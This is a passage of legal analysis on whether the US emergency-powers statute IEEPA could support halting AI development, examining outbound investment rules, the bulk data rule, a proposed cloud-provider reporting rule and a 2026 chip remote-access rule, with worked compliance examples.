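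An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for a system trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The rule also bans investment if the developer intends the system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or designed it exclusively for one of those purposes, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

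Below those limits, investors must report a deal if the system used more than 10²³ operations, if the developer designed it partly for military or surveillance purposes, or if the developer intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots. A deal that would otherwise need only a report is illegal if the Chinese company is on one of several government blacklists.

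A developer could stay under the thresholds by combining several smaller models, or by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The US Treasury therefore requires investors to add up the compute used to train every model that went into the system. If a Chinese company used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model distilled from one that took 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the investment is illegal.

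A company can also become a developer by substantially modifying someone else's model, for instance by removing its safeguards. But adapting a model only for internal, non-commercial use usually does not make a company a developer. That exception would be a large gap in a halt order, because a frontier lab's own use of its models may be what the government most wants to stop.

### A fund in Delaware and a lab in Texas

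Suppose a Delaware venture fund wants to pay $50 million for 8% of a private AI company in Shanghai. The company has trained a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is over the limit by 20%, so the fund may not buy the shares. The ban applies even though the stake is only 8%, because there is no minimum stake. If the fund bought the shares anyway, it would face a civil penalty of up to $100 million, twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could force it to sell. If the company had used only 10 trillion tokens, the total would have been 6 × 10²⁴, and the fund could have bought the shares and filed a report.

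The Shanghai company may not want to disclose how much compute it used. The fund is responsible for what it could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", so it cannot escape liability by not asking. The Treasury considers whether the investor asked questions, sought contractual assurances and noticed warning signs such as evasive answers. An investor who makes a proper inquiry and still has no reason to know that the deal is covered has not broken the rule. If the investor learns after closing that the deal was covered, it has 30 days to report it.

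If an American-owned lab in Texas trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the limit for the Chinese company, Part 850 does not apply. This is because the lab is not a covered foreign person and training a model is not one of the six kinds of deal the rule covers. The Delaware fund can invest as much as it likes in the lab, and neither has to tell the Treasury how large the model is.

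The rule could apply to the Texas lab if it moved its work to China or took on a Chinese partner. The lab could not open a subsidiary in Shanghai to train a model of that size. It also could not form a joint venture with a Chinese company to train one, even if the venture operated entirely in Texas, because the rule covers joint ventures "wherever located". This is the closest Part 850 comes to stopping AI development on American soil, and the lab could still train the same model in the same building without the Chinese partner.

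A president could similarly use IEEPA to keep foreign money out of an American lab, since a foreign buyer plainly has an interest in the shares it is buying. That could slow a lab that depended on foreign investors. It would not stop Americans from funding the lab, because an American who buys new shares from an American company is not dealing with a foreigner. IEEPA could cover that purchase only if the company's existing foreign shareholders were enough to bring it under the law. Part 850 does not support that broader argument, because the Treasury never had to rely on it.

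### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives abroad

An American company could otherwise easily evade a ban on American investment by investing through a subsidiary in, say, Ireland. The rule therefore requires U.S. persons to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any foreign entity they control from making a deal that would be illegal for an American. Control generally means holding more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, but a fund's general partner or investment adviser also controls it. When judging whether a parent did enough, the Treasury looks at things like internal controls, staff training and whether the parent used its shareholder rights. The American parent must also report any deal by its foreign subsidiary that an American would have to report.

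A U.S. person with executive authority at a foreign company that no American controls, such as a London fund, may not order or approve an investment that would be illegal for an American. The company may still make the investment if that person stays out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations.

These duties would be useful in a halt order because an American lab barred from training a model at home might try to train it through an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary would be a foreign national with an interest in its own computers and in the model it was training, so the property-interest condition would be easy to meet. Oddly, this means IEEPA gives the president a better claim to control an American lab's training abroad than its training in the United States.

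### The objection about information

During the rulemaking, one commenter argued that IEEPA could not support the rule at all. The commenter said the rule was meant to cut off Chinese companies' access to American expertise and professional networks, and that giving them this access was a sharing of information, which the informational-materials exception protects.

The objection had some merit, because Biden had named these benefits as a reason for the order. The US Treasury answered that it was regulating transactions and that nobody needed its permission to share expertise or make introductions. It quoted IEEPA's property clause and said the statute "unambiguously" gave the president power over such deals. Part 850 states that it does not directly or indirectly regulate anything the exceptions protect.

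Under this rule, an adviser in New York can give a Chinese AI company free advice but cannot buy its shares, even if the advice is worth more to the company than the money. The government could try the same approach with an AI model by leaving its written answers alone and forbidding the lab's paid contract to supply them to a foreign customer. That would be a harder case than Part 850, because the customer is paying for the answers themselves, while an investor is buying part of a company.

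Another commenter told the Treasury to keep *Loper Bright* in mind. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes for themselves and stop deferring to agencies' readings. An AI company could cite the decision to challenge a very broad definition of a foreign "interest". The government would reply that section 1704 of IEEPA expressly allows the president to define terms, and that the Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can delegate that job. The outbound rule did not seriously raise this problem, because a Chinese interest in a Chinese company fits an ordinary definition of the term.

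### The 2025 act and the proposed ban on all AI

Congress gave the program its own statute on December 18, 2025, when it enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defense authorization law. The act adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law best known for letting the president direct private industry for national defense. The US Treasury's proposed rule under the act, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), describes this title as establishing "a statutory basis" for the program.

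Biden's order covered only China. The COINS Act also covers other countries, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original three technology sectors. The Treasury secretary can add more after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, according to the department's press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

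Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to issue regulations, so the deadline is March 13, 2027. The Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7. Part 850 remains in force until a final rule replaces it with a new Part 851.

The proposal would ban investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system", according to *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. This is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, self-driving cars and drones, as the research firm Rhodium Group explains in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

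| What the Chinese company develops | Part 850, now in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, primarily on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Ban | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Ban |
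| Other AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Report | Ban |
| Any other AI | No duty | Ban |

The Treasury rejected covering the whole AI sector in 2024 because it expected the economic impact to be much greater. It has changed its mind, according to Rhodium Group, because the technology is moving too fast for any single benchmark to pick out advanced models. A halt order that defined frontier models by their training compute would have the same weakness. Developers would have a strong incentive to build equally capable models with less compute, and the government would have to keep lowering the threshold. It could remove the threshold altogether, as the Treasury now proposes for investment in Chinese AI companies, but that would be far more disruptive at home, because a ban on developing any AI in America would cover much of the software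 industry and not just a limited group of investors.

The proposal would also make it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the rule by moving abroad. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American firm Benchmark in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposal would cover a company if a Chinese person could direct its management, by contract or otherwise, even without owning half of it. American executives at foreign companies would have to report some deals personally. Investments of $50,000 or less would be exempt, Wiseman and Tang report. The proposal would widen the range of foreign companies that Americans may not fund, but it would not restrict what a lab with no foreign control could train.

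### What the act implies about IEEPA

The government could cite the COINS Act as evidence that Congress accepted Biden's use of IEEPA. The program had been running for almost a year, on a legal theory the Treasury had explained publicly. Congress kept the basic design of bans and reporting requirements and extended it to more countries and technologies, when it could have ended the program or objected that the president had overstepped. Congress also said that restricting some of these investments was necessary for national security.

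An AI company could draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that Congress would have had little reason to write a separate law if IEEPA already gave the president secure control over American capital. The company could also quote the Treasury's remark about a statutory basis to suggest that the program had lacked one before. Congress also attached conditions, such as requiring the Treasury to consult congressional committees before adding a technology. A president who used IEEPA to halt an American industry would be claiming much more power with fewer conditions.

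The company's argument is the weaker of the two, because there is a simpler explanation for the COINS Act. Even members of Congress who were sure that Biden's order was legal would have had good reason to want a statute, since a new president could have revoked the order on the first day or let the emergency lapse. IEEPA also only permits the president to act, while the COINS Act requires the Treasury to issue rules. The Treasury's remark probably means only that the program now has its own statute, since the department insisted in 2024 that IEEPA authorized the rule.

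The government's argument is better but gives it limited support. Congress endorsed a policy, which does not mean it endorsed a reading of IEEPA. Congress approved Franklin Roosevelt's bank closure within days, for example, even though the 1917 act had not allowed it. Courts are also wary of using the views of a later Congress to interpret a law from 1977. Even if Congress did accept Biden's legal theory, it accepted control over Americans' dealings with foreign companies. That theory did not depend on a slight foreign interest being enough to justify control over an otherwise domestic business. The related argument from long presidential practice came up in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case.

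Trump renewed the emergency in a Federal Register notice on August 3, 2026, more than seven months after Congress acted. He had a practical reason, since Part 850 still depends on IEEPA. Once the final rule takes effect under the Defense Production Act, the program will no longer need the emergency. As a precedent, Part 850 will then show what presidents did with IEEPA until Congress replaced it as the program's legal basis.

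### No court test

Part 850 does not appear to have faced a lawsuit, so the Treasury's reading of IEEPA remains untested in this setting. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that everyone accepts the rule, though the government might cite it as such, because few investors had much to gain from suing. The Treasury expected at most 318 deals a year to need a report, and it received only about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to its 2026 proposal. An investor who cannot buy into a Shanghai AI company can put the money into a different company, which is cheaper and quicker than suing the government.

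Lawyers may also have advised investors that a challenge would fail. An American buying part of a Chinese company is close to the center of what Congress meant IEEPA to cover, and the government had already used the act to stop new investment in Burma in 1997. The lack of a challenge is therefore some evidence that the outbound rule is lawful, but hardly any evidence that the president could order a lab in Texas to stop training AI models. Unlike the investors, the lab could not just put its money elsewhere, and it would have a much better argument that no foreigner had an interest in the property.

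## The bulk sensitive data rule

In February 2024 Biden used IEEPA to restrict which foreigners may access large collections of data about Americans. Under the Justice Department rule that followed, an American company with a large set of health data may not let an engineer in China work with it unless the company secures its systems, keeps records for ten years and passes a yearly audit. The data rule can force a company to change how its own databases work, which the outbound investment rule does not, so it is a better test of whether IEEPA can be used to regulate an American firm's internal operations.

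### An emergency over Americans' data

In *Executive Order 14117*, Biden (2024) found that certain governments' continuing efforts to get Americans' sensitive data were an unusual and extraordinary threat. He wrote that these governments could use the data for espionage and blackmail, and to create and refine AI.

Biden expanded the emergency that Trump had declared in 2019 over the technology supply chain rather than declaring a separate one. He treated the data problem as part of the same foreign danger and repeated the finding that IEEPA requires, though the expansion looks like a shortcut because the statute requires a new declaration for a new threat. A president who wanted to restrict AI development might also try to expand the 2019 emergency instead of declaring a new one.

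Biden told the attorney general to regulate the "holding" and "use" of property as well as its transfer, if a foreign country or national had an interest in it. But he limited the program to dealings that could give a country of concern access to the data. He also ruled out a general requirement to store or process data inside the United States.

The Department of Justice published the rule, 28 C.F.R. Part 202, in January 2025 as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It took effect on April 8, 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Baker, Palmieri and Bryant (2025) say in *DOJ Regulation to Protect Americans' Personal Data Takes Effect* that this shows continuity between administrations. The requirements for compliance programs, audits and some reports took effect on October 6, 2025.

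### Which data and which people

The six countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies once a dataset about Americans passes a certain size, which depends on how sensitive the data is.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data, such as DNA sequences | More than 100 people |
| Data on gene regulation, proteins or RNA (other "human 'omic" data) | More than 1,000 people |
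| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 meters | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The count covers the previous 12 months and adds together all dealings between the same American and the same foreign party. Removing names or encrypting the files does not lower the count, because the department thinks buyers can often identify people by combining datasets. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for data that a seller markets as about current or recent federal employees.

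The department set the thresholds by order of magnitude and conceded that anything more precise would be too speculative. To explain why it would not raise them, it described 50 American companies that each give the same foreign buyer the genomes of 99 people, leaving the buyer with nearly 5,000 genomes. Oddly, the rule as adopted allows this, because each company stays under the threshold of 100 people.

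The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, and the department specifically mentions trade secrets as an example. A frontier model's weights and source code would normally be excluded too. Part 202 therefore protects the personal records a company might use to train a model, but usually not the model itself.

A covered person is usually a foreign individual or company with ties to one of the six countries of concern. A foreign company qualifies if it is organized or has its main office in one of those countries, or if the country's government or other covered persons own at least half of it. A foreign individual qualifies if they live mainly in a country of concern, or work for its government or for a covered company.

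Location matters much more than citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in Boston is a U.S. person under the rule, not a covered person. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company is not a covered person either. An American company is not a covered person even if a resident of Venezuela owns half of it. However, the attorney general can designate anyone, including an American, as a covered person for reasons such as acting on behalf of a country of concern.

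### Banned deals and restricted deals

Part 202 covers four kinds of commercial deal that give a covered person access to the data: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements.

The rule bans data brokerage, which means selling or licensing data to someone who did not collect it directly from the people concerned. It also bans any of the four kinds of deal if it gives a covered person access to bulk genomic or other 'omic data, or to human tissue or blood from which someone could derive such data. Samples are exempt if the recipient will use them only to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

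The other vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means American companies may enter into them if they meet certain conditions. A vendor agreement is any purchase of goods or services, including cloud computing. Employment includes serving on the board. Investment means acquiring an interest in an American company or American real estate, except through a passive investment. A covered person's investment is passive if it takes a form such as publicly traded shares or a limited partnership, gives them less than 10% of the company, and carries no influence beyond the usual rights of minority shareholders.

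The department considered banning all of these agreements. It cited the March 2024 indictment of a Google engineer as evidence that employees were a danger. The engineer allegedly took more than 500 files, including details of the company's AI supercomputers, while secretly working for two Chinese companies. The case is a poor example for this rule because Part 202 would not have protected the files, which were company secrets and not personal data.

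The department decided that security measures could reduce the risk enough. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the requirements. A company must have basic cybersecurity policies, control who can enter its systems, and protect the data with methods such as masking it, encrypting it or collecting less of it. Together, these measures must stop the covered person from seeing records that identify people, or that anyone could decrypt with commonly available technology.

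A company can satisfy the security requirements by denying access altogether. The rule still covers the deal even though nobody has access, because the department defined "access" without regard to the effect of the security measures.

The company must also run a compliance program, according to the Department of Justice's fact sheet on the rule, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*. It must verify and log what data moves, how much, to whom and for what purpose, and keep the records for ten years. A responsible officer or employee certifies the written policies each year, and an independent auditor checks the company's compliance. The department had wanted outside auditors, but after several commenters asked for a lighter burden, it agreed to accept internal auditors who are independent enough.

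Commerce can also attach conditions in its supply-chain reviews, but an official decides what each company must do. Under Part 202, the conditions apply automatically and the government does not review the deal first. The Justice Department expected about 1,500 companies with restricted deals and 3,000 data brokers to bear costs, and put the total at around $459 million a year. A president could use the same design to impose security rules on every AI developer that has certain foreign dealings, without investigating any developer.

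### Sales to other foreign buyers

An American company may sell bulk data to a buyer in Switzerland, but the contract must bar the buyer from reselling the data or otherwise passing it on commercially to a country of concern or covered person. If the seller knows or suspects that the buyer has broken this term, it must tell the Justice Department.

One commenter asked for exceptions for minor, accidental or good-faith breaches. The Department of Justice refused, because even an innocent transfer gives the data to someone who should not have it. The department did not prescribe how a seller should monitor its buyers, though it suggested periodic reviews. A seller that deliberately ignores warning signs is liable. Sellers also had to change contracts signed before April 2025 if the sales continued.

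Here the government regulates a deal whose only foreign party may be a Swiss company that has done nothing wrong. This supports the view that the foreigner whose interest brings a deal under IEEPA does not have to be the one who poses the threat. A president could use the same method to make American AI companies write resale bans into their contracts with all foreign customers. That would give him considerable control over foreign access to a model, but it would not affect a developer with no foreign customers.

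### A medical AI company with an engineer in Shenzhen

Suppose an American-owned company in Boston holds the health records of 200,000 American patients and is training a diagnostic model on them. One of its engineers lives in Shenzhen and logs in remotely.

The dataset is twenty times the threshold for health data, and the engineer is a covered person because he lives in China. If his job involves access to the records, his employment is a restricted transaction. The company must either deny him access to the records or show him a version that meets CISA's standards. He could probably still write training code and test it on masked records. The company would also have to log the relevant data flows, adopt written policies and arrange the yearly audit, which only has to cover its restricted transactions.

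If he cannot do the job without records that identify patients, the company has to give the work to someone else. The department expected such cases to be fairly rare. It accepted that the result would be a ban in practice unless it granted a license, which it expected to do only rarely.

Hiring the Shenzhen engineer as a freelancer would not avoid these conditions, because they also apply to vendor agreements. A freelancer in Toronto would be a covered person too if she also worked for a company based in Hong Kong. But if the Shenzhen engineer moved to Boston, he would become a U.S. person, and the company could give him every record without any of these duties.

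The rules are stricter if the dataset includes the DNA sequences of 150 patients. No security measure would make it legal to give the engineer a job with access to the sequences. Encryption would not be enough, because the department's examples treat it as illegal for technical staff in a country of concern to have access to encrypted genomic data.

The rest of the company's work can continue unchanged. Its American staff can train on all 200,000 records, unmasked, with as much computing power as they like. They can use the finished model internally and sell it to American hospitals. The company needs no approval to start a training run, and its reports to the government would describe the data only in general terms.

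The American company could even store the records with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person but employs database managers in China. Those employment contracts are between foreigners, so the rule does not cover them unless the American company chose this arrangement to evade the rule.

Licensing the model to a hospital in Beijing is a harder question. One commenter worried that the rule would treat a model as equivalent to its training data. The department answered that the core question is whether the model could reveal the underlying records, and that access to an algorithm is not in itself access to its training data. The rule would therefore let the Boston company license a model that only returned a diagnosis, but not one that users could get to reproduce patients' records. The same reasoning suggests that the engineer in Shenzhen could work on the model's weights if he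 could not extract the records from them, although export controls might still stop him.

Two exemptions could change the outcome. The rule exempts work under a federal grant or contract, so the company might avoid these duties for a project funded by the National Institutes of Health. It also exempts deals that are part of clinical investigations regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Separately, the rule does not restrict unpaid scientific collaboration. A researcher could share the data with a Chinese co-author if no money or other benefit was involved, but not in return for a grant from a Chinese university.

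### How the department defended its authority

One commenter argued that the emergency was no longer necessary because Congress had passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in 2024, which also restricts sales by data brokers. The Department of Justice replied that no court can review the president's declaration of an emergency, and that the department had no power to revisit it. It added that the act does not cover restricted transactions such as employment. An AI company that told a court there was no real emergency could expect the same answer, so it would do better to argue about the property-interest condition or the exceptions.

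The department copied three of IEEPA's four exceptions into the rule: personal communications, travel, and information or informational materials. It left out the fourth, for humanitarian donations, which has little to do with data.

The third of these caused the most argument, because a dataset is information in the ordinary sense. The department limited the exception to "expressive" material, such as films, artworks and news, and excluded data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". It reasoned that Congress wanted to protect the exchange of ideas and chose its examples accordingly. A commenter objected that the First Amendment protects data as speech, so the exception must cover it. The department answered that Congress had not written all of First Amendment law into the statute, and that courts have often upheld limits on selling customers' financial and other personal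 information.

Another commenter raised *Loper Bright*, as someone had in the outbound rulemaking. The department responded that IEEPA expressly lets the president define its terms. It also argued that its definition was the best reading of the statute. If so, the definition would not need a court's deference.

The definition also excludes material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the date of the deal, so the exception does not protect the sale of a dataset that a covered person orders built to its specifications.

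The government could use these two limits against an AI developer that wants to keep its foreign customers. It could describe a model's weights as functional data, and it could argue that a chatbot's answer, even a poem, falls outside the exception because it does not exist when the customer pays for a subscription. But the department wrote this definition for personal data, and a table of blood-test results is much further from the exchange of ideas than a written answer is. A court that accepted the definition for Part 202 could still reject it for a chatbot.

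### Deals between Americans

The department stated repeatedly that it was not regulating purely domestic transactions between U.S. persons, including the collection, processing and use of data inside the United States. In one of its examples, an American app company gives users' data to an American advertising exchange, which passes the data on to advertisers in a country of concern. The exchange has broken the law, but the app company's transfer to the exchange "would not be a transaction because it is between U.S. persons".

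This is some of the best evidence an AI company could cite. Part 202 defines a "transaction" in nearly the same words as IEEPA, with the same property-interest condition, and defines "interest" as broadly as the supply-chain program does. If a few foreign shareholders were enough to create such an interest, many deals between large American companies would be transactions, and the department could not have dismissed the app company's transfer without asking who owned the two companies. In the connected-car rule, however, Commerce seems to have assumed that foreign shareholders can create such an interest, since it exempted some companies from paperwork if their only foreign interest came from shareholders.

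The government could respond that the department states in the rule that its examples do not alter the meaning of the text. The department may also have left domestic deals alone for policy reasons, without deciding that IEEPA could not reach them. And it made an exception for deals with Americans whom it designates as covered persons.

That exception affects domestic business more than any other part of the rule. If the attorney general designated an American company, other Americans could no longer sell it bulk personal data, and they could hire it to process such data only under the security conditions. A company can be designated for being "likely to become" subject to a country of concern's direction. A designation takes effect immediately, without advance notice, and can rest on classified evidence. The department refused a commenter's request to limit designations to foreign persons.

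The department seems to have been thinking mainly of American subsidiaries of Chinese and Russian companies, whose parents supply a foreign interest. A foreign interest would be much harder to find if the attorney general designated an American-owned company for knowingly causing a violation of the rule, because the definition of a transaction still requires a foreign interest in the property, and designation does not create one. Even a valid designation would only limit the data that others could share with the company. It would not prohibit the company from training a model on data it already had.

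### Penalties and lawsuits

Violations carry IEEPA's usual civil and criminal penalties. The department made civil liability somewhat narrower than in most sanctions programs, where a company can be liable for an innocent mistake. Under the data rule's main prohibitions, a company is liable only if it knew or reasonably should have known what it was doing. An American cloud provider is therefore not liable merely because a customer uses its servers for an illegal deal.

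A separate enforcement policy covered the first three months, until July 8, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page. The department updated its answers to common questions that September. As in other IEEPA programs, the department can demand sworn reports and subpoena documents and witnesses.

The department wrote the rule so that if a court struck down one part, such as the record-keeping duties, the rest would survive. It also expected designated persons to be able to challenge their designation in court. AI developers would learn the most from a suit by an American-owned company on the list, because the government would have to explain what foreign interest it had found. They would learn much less from a suit over the engineer in Shenzhen, since a foreigner's employment contract plainly gives him an interest in something.

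### How far the rule reaches inside a company

Part 202 can determine who inside an American firm may open a database, how the firm encrypts it and what an auditor inspects. The effects may also spread beyond the foreign deal. One commenter explained that engineers in a global company often have routine access to user data, so it could be cheaper to adopt the security measures across the whole company than deal by deal. The department thought this workable. A company that did this would be changing how its American staff worked because of a few colleagues abroad.

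But a company owes these duties only while it deals with a covered person. The Boston company could let the engineer go or move him to Massachusetts, and Part 202 would no longer govern how it protected the records. On its Data Security page, the department describes the program as "effectively export controls", and that is about right. The rule sets the terms on which Americans may deal with certain foreigners, and some of those terms concern the American company's internal operations.

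A president could try to get closer to a halt by forbidding foreign dealings that AI developers cannot easily give up, unless they met conditions of his choosing. Few developers need an engineer in Shenzhen, but most need chips from Taiwan and many depend on foreign customers. A requirement to protect the model's weights from theft would closely follow the data rule, because it would address the danger of foreigners obtaining the model. A requirement to stop training would be much harder to defend as a condition of selling subscriptions in France. The government could argue that stopping training prevents theft by leaving no model to steal, but by the same reasoning the Justice Department could have told the Boston company to delete its patients' records.

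## The proposed rule for cloud providers that train foreign customers' models

The data rule leaves an American company free to train any model on data it already has. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed an IEEPA rule that addressed AI training directly. It would have required American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer rented their computers to train a powerful model, and it would have let Commerce make them close accounts that foreign hackers used. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule, so it never bound anyone. It is still the closest the government has come to using IEEPA to regulate AI training inside the United States.

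### From hacking to AI training

President Barack Obama declared the underlying emergency on April 1, 2015, so that the government could freeze the property of foreign hackers. He defined the threat as malicious cyber activity originating "in whole or in substantial part, outside the United States", according to Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), which reprints a renewal notice. That definition closely follows IEEPA's requirement about where a threat originates, and it covers hackers in any foreign country.

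Trump applied the emergency to cloud computing on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, in Executive Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. The order concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computers over the internet and run their own software on them. A hacker can rent American servers for an attack, abandon them and quickly rent others. A foreign company that resells the servers may not know who the hacker is. Trump told Commerce to propose rules for identifying foreign customers and cutting off those who abused the service.

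On October 30, 2023, Biden issued a broad order on AI that told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person rented American computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He informed Congress under IEEPA, in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), that the order was a further step against the national emergency declared in 2015.

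Neither president declared a new emergency, so after eight years a declaration about hacking had come to cover AI training. This precedent would help a government restrict a model because of its hacking abilities, but it would help much less if the government feared that an American model might escape its developer's control.

### What a cloud provider would have had to do

The duties Commerce proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to any U.S. person offering IaaS, including American resellers and companies that offered only free trials. Commerce left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed Trump's order. A service would have counted as IaaS only if customers could run software of their own choosing, so an AI developer that sold only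 access to its chatbot would probably not have been a provider.

Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses. It would have verified the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Commerce did not ask for national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check. A provider could have applied for an exemption if it followed good security practices to prevent abuse.

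American customers would also have had to provide the basic information, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A president could use the same reasoning to demand records from every AI developer to find those with foreign dealings. But this reasoning supports only a demand for information. Commerce did not propose to restrict how American customers used the servers, and it asked whether providers should have to delete the data of accounts that turned out to be entirely American.

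The proposed rule would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own identification programs and report their foreign customers' large training runs to the American provider, which would have passed the reports to Commerce. The provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that did not report. Commerce could therefore have regulated a deal between two foreigners through the American company whose computers they used.

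If a deal could allow a foreign customer to train a reportable model, the provider would have had to tell Commerce about the customer and the training run. This duty would have begun once the provider knew of such a deal or was aware that one was highly probable. Commerce could have inferred that awareness if the provider deliberately avoided the facts. The proposal required a report rather than a license, so the customer could have kept training.

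The power to stop a customer came from Trump's order. After an investigation, the secretary of commerce could have barred a foreign person's accounts or put conditions on them if that person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to people who used them that way. The secretary could also have acted against a whole foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there did so, which would have affected innocent customers too. Training an enormous AI model would not by itself have given Commerce grounds to close a foreign company's account.

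### Which training runs counted

A training run was reportable if the model met two conditions. First, it had to have the technical characteristics of a "dual-use foundation model", Biden's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security, or other "technical parameters of concern". Second, it had to have capabilities that could help with or automate part of a cyberattack, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing passwords, choosing targets or controlling hacked machines remotely. Commerce also counted the ability to spread disinformation.

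Commerce left the technical conditions in this definition to the secretary, who would have published them in the Federal Register as binding conditions, possibly including a threshold for training compute, and updated them as the technology changed. Until then, Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the outbound investment rule bans Americans from funding a Chinese developer. The order also covered only models trained on a very large, tightly connected cluster of computers in a single data center.

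A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may know little about what the customer's model can do, so providers would probably have relied on the compute threshold and reported any foreign customer's training run that exceeded it. The proposed rule defined "training" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which covered adapting an existing model as well as building a new one.

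In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported identifying customers but advised Commerce to delay the AI reports until American allies had matching rules. Without those rules, a foreign developer that wanted to avoid the reports could have rented computers from a European company instead.

### What became of the proposal

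Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. That removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, the part of the proposal that mattered for AI. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce still had a basis for identifying foreign customers and cutting off abusers. Commerce does not seem to have used that basis. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a database entry for the proposal, shows no final rule.

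The proposal is weaker precedent than the Kaspersky ban or the data rule because no company had to comply with it and no court had reason to examine it. But Trump withdrew the AI order for policy reasons, not because anyone had shown that IEEPA could not support the reports, so another president could order Commerce to try again to require them.

### The November 2026 rule on chips abroad

Commerce returned to remote computing in 2026, using a different statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's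 ultimate parent is headquartered there. Commerce exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several data centers that function as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

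The rule also covers chips that have been abroad for years. A data center in Malaysia that starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company may need a license even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, or "face future export restrictions".

This rule amends the Export Administration Regulations, whose main statutory basis is ECRA, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. Commerce therefore did not need a foreign interest in anyone's property. But it had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Commerce largely avoided this problem by controlling the chips according to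 their use, rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export.

That solution seems to leave out servers in the United States. The rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas has not left the country, and these regulations use "in-country" transfers to mean transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also describes the target as data centers in third countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas therefore appears to fall outside the rule, although the 2024 proposal would have covered it.

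### Why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act

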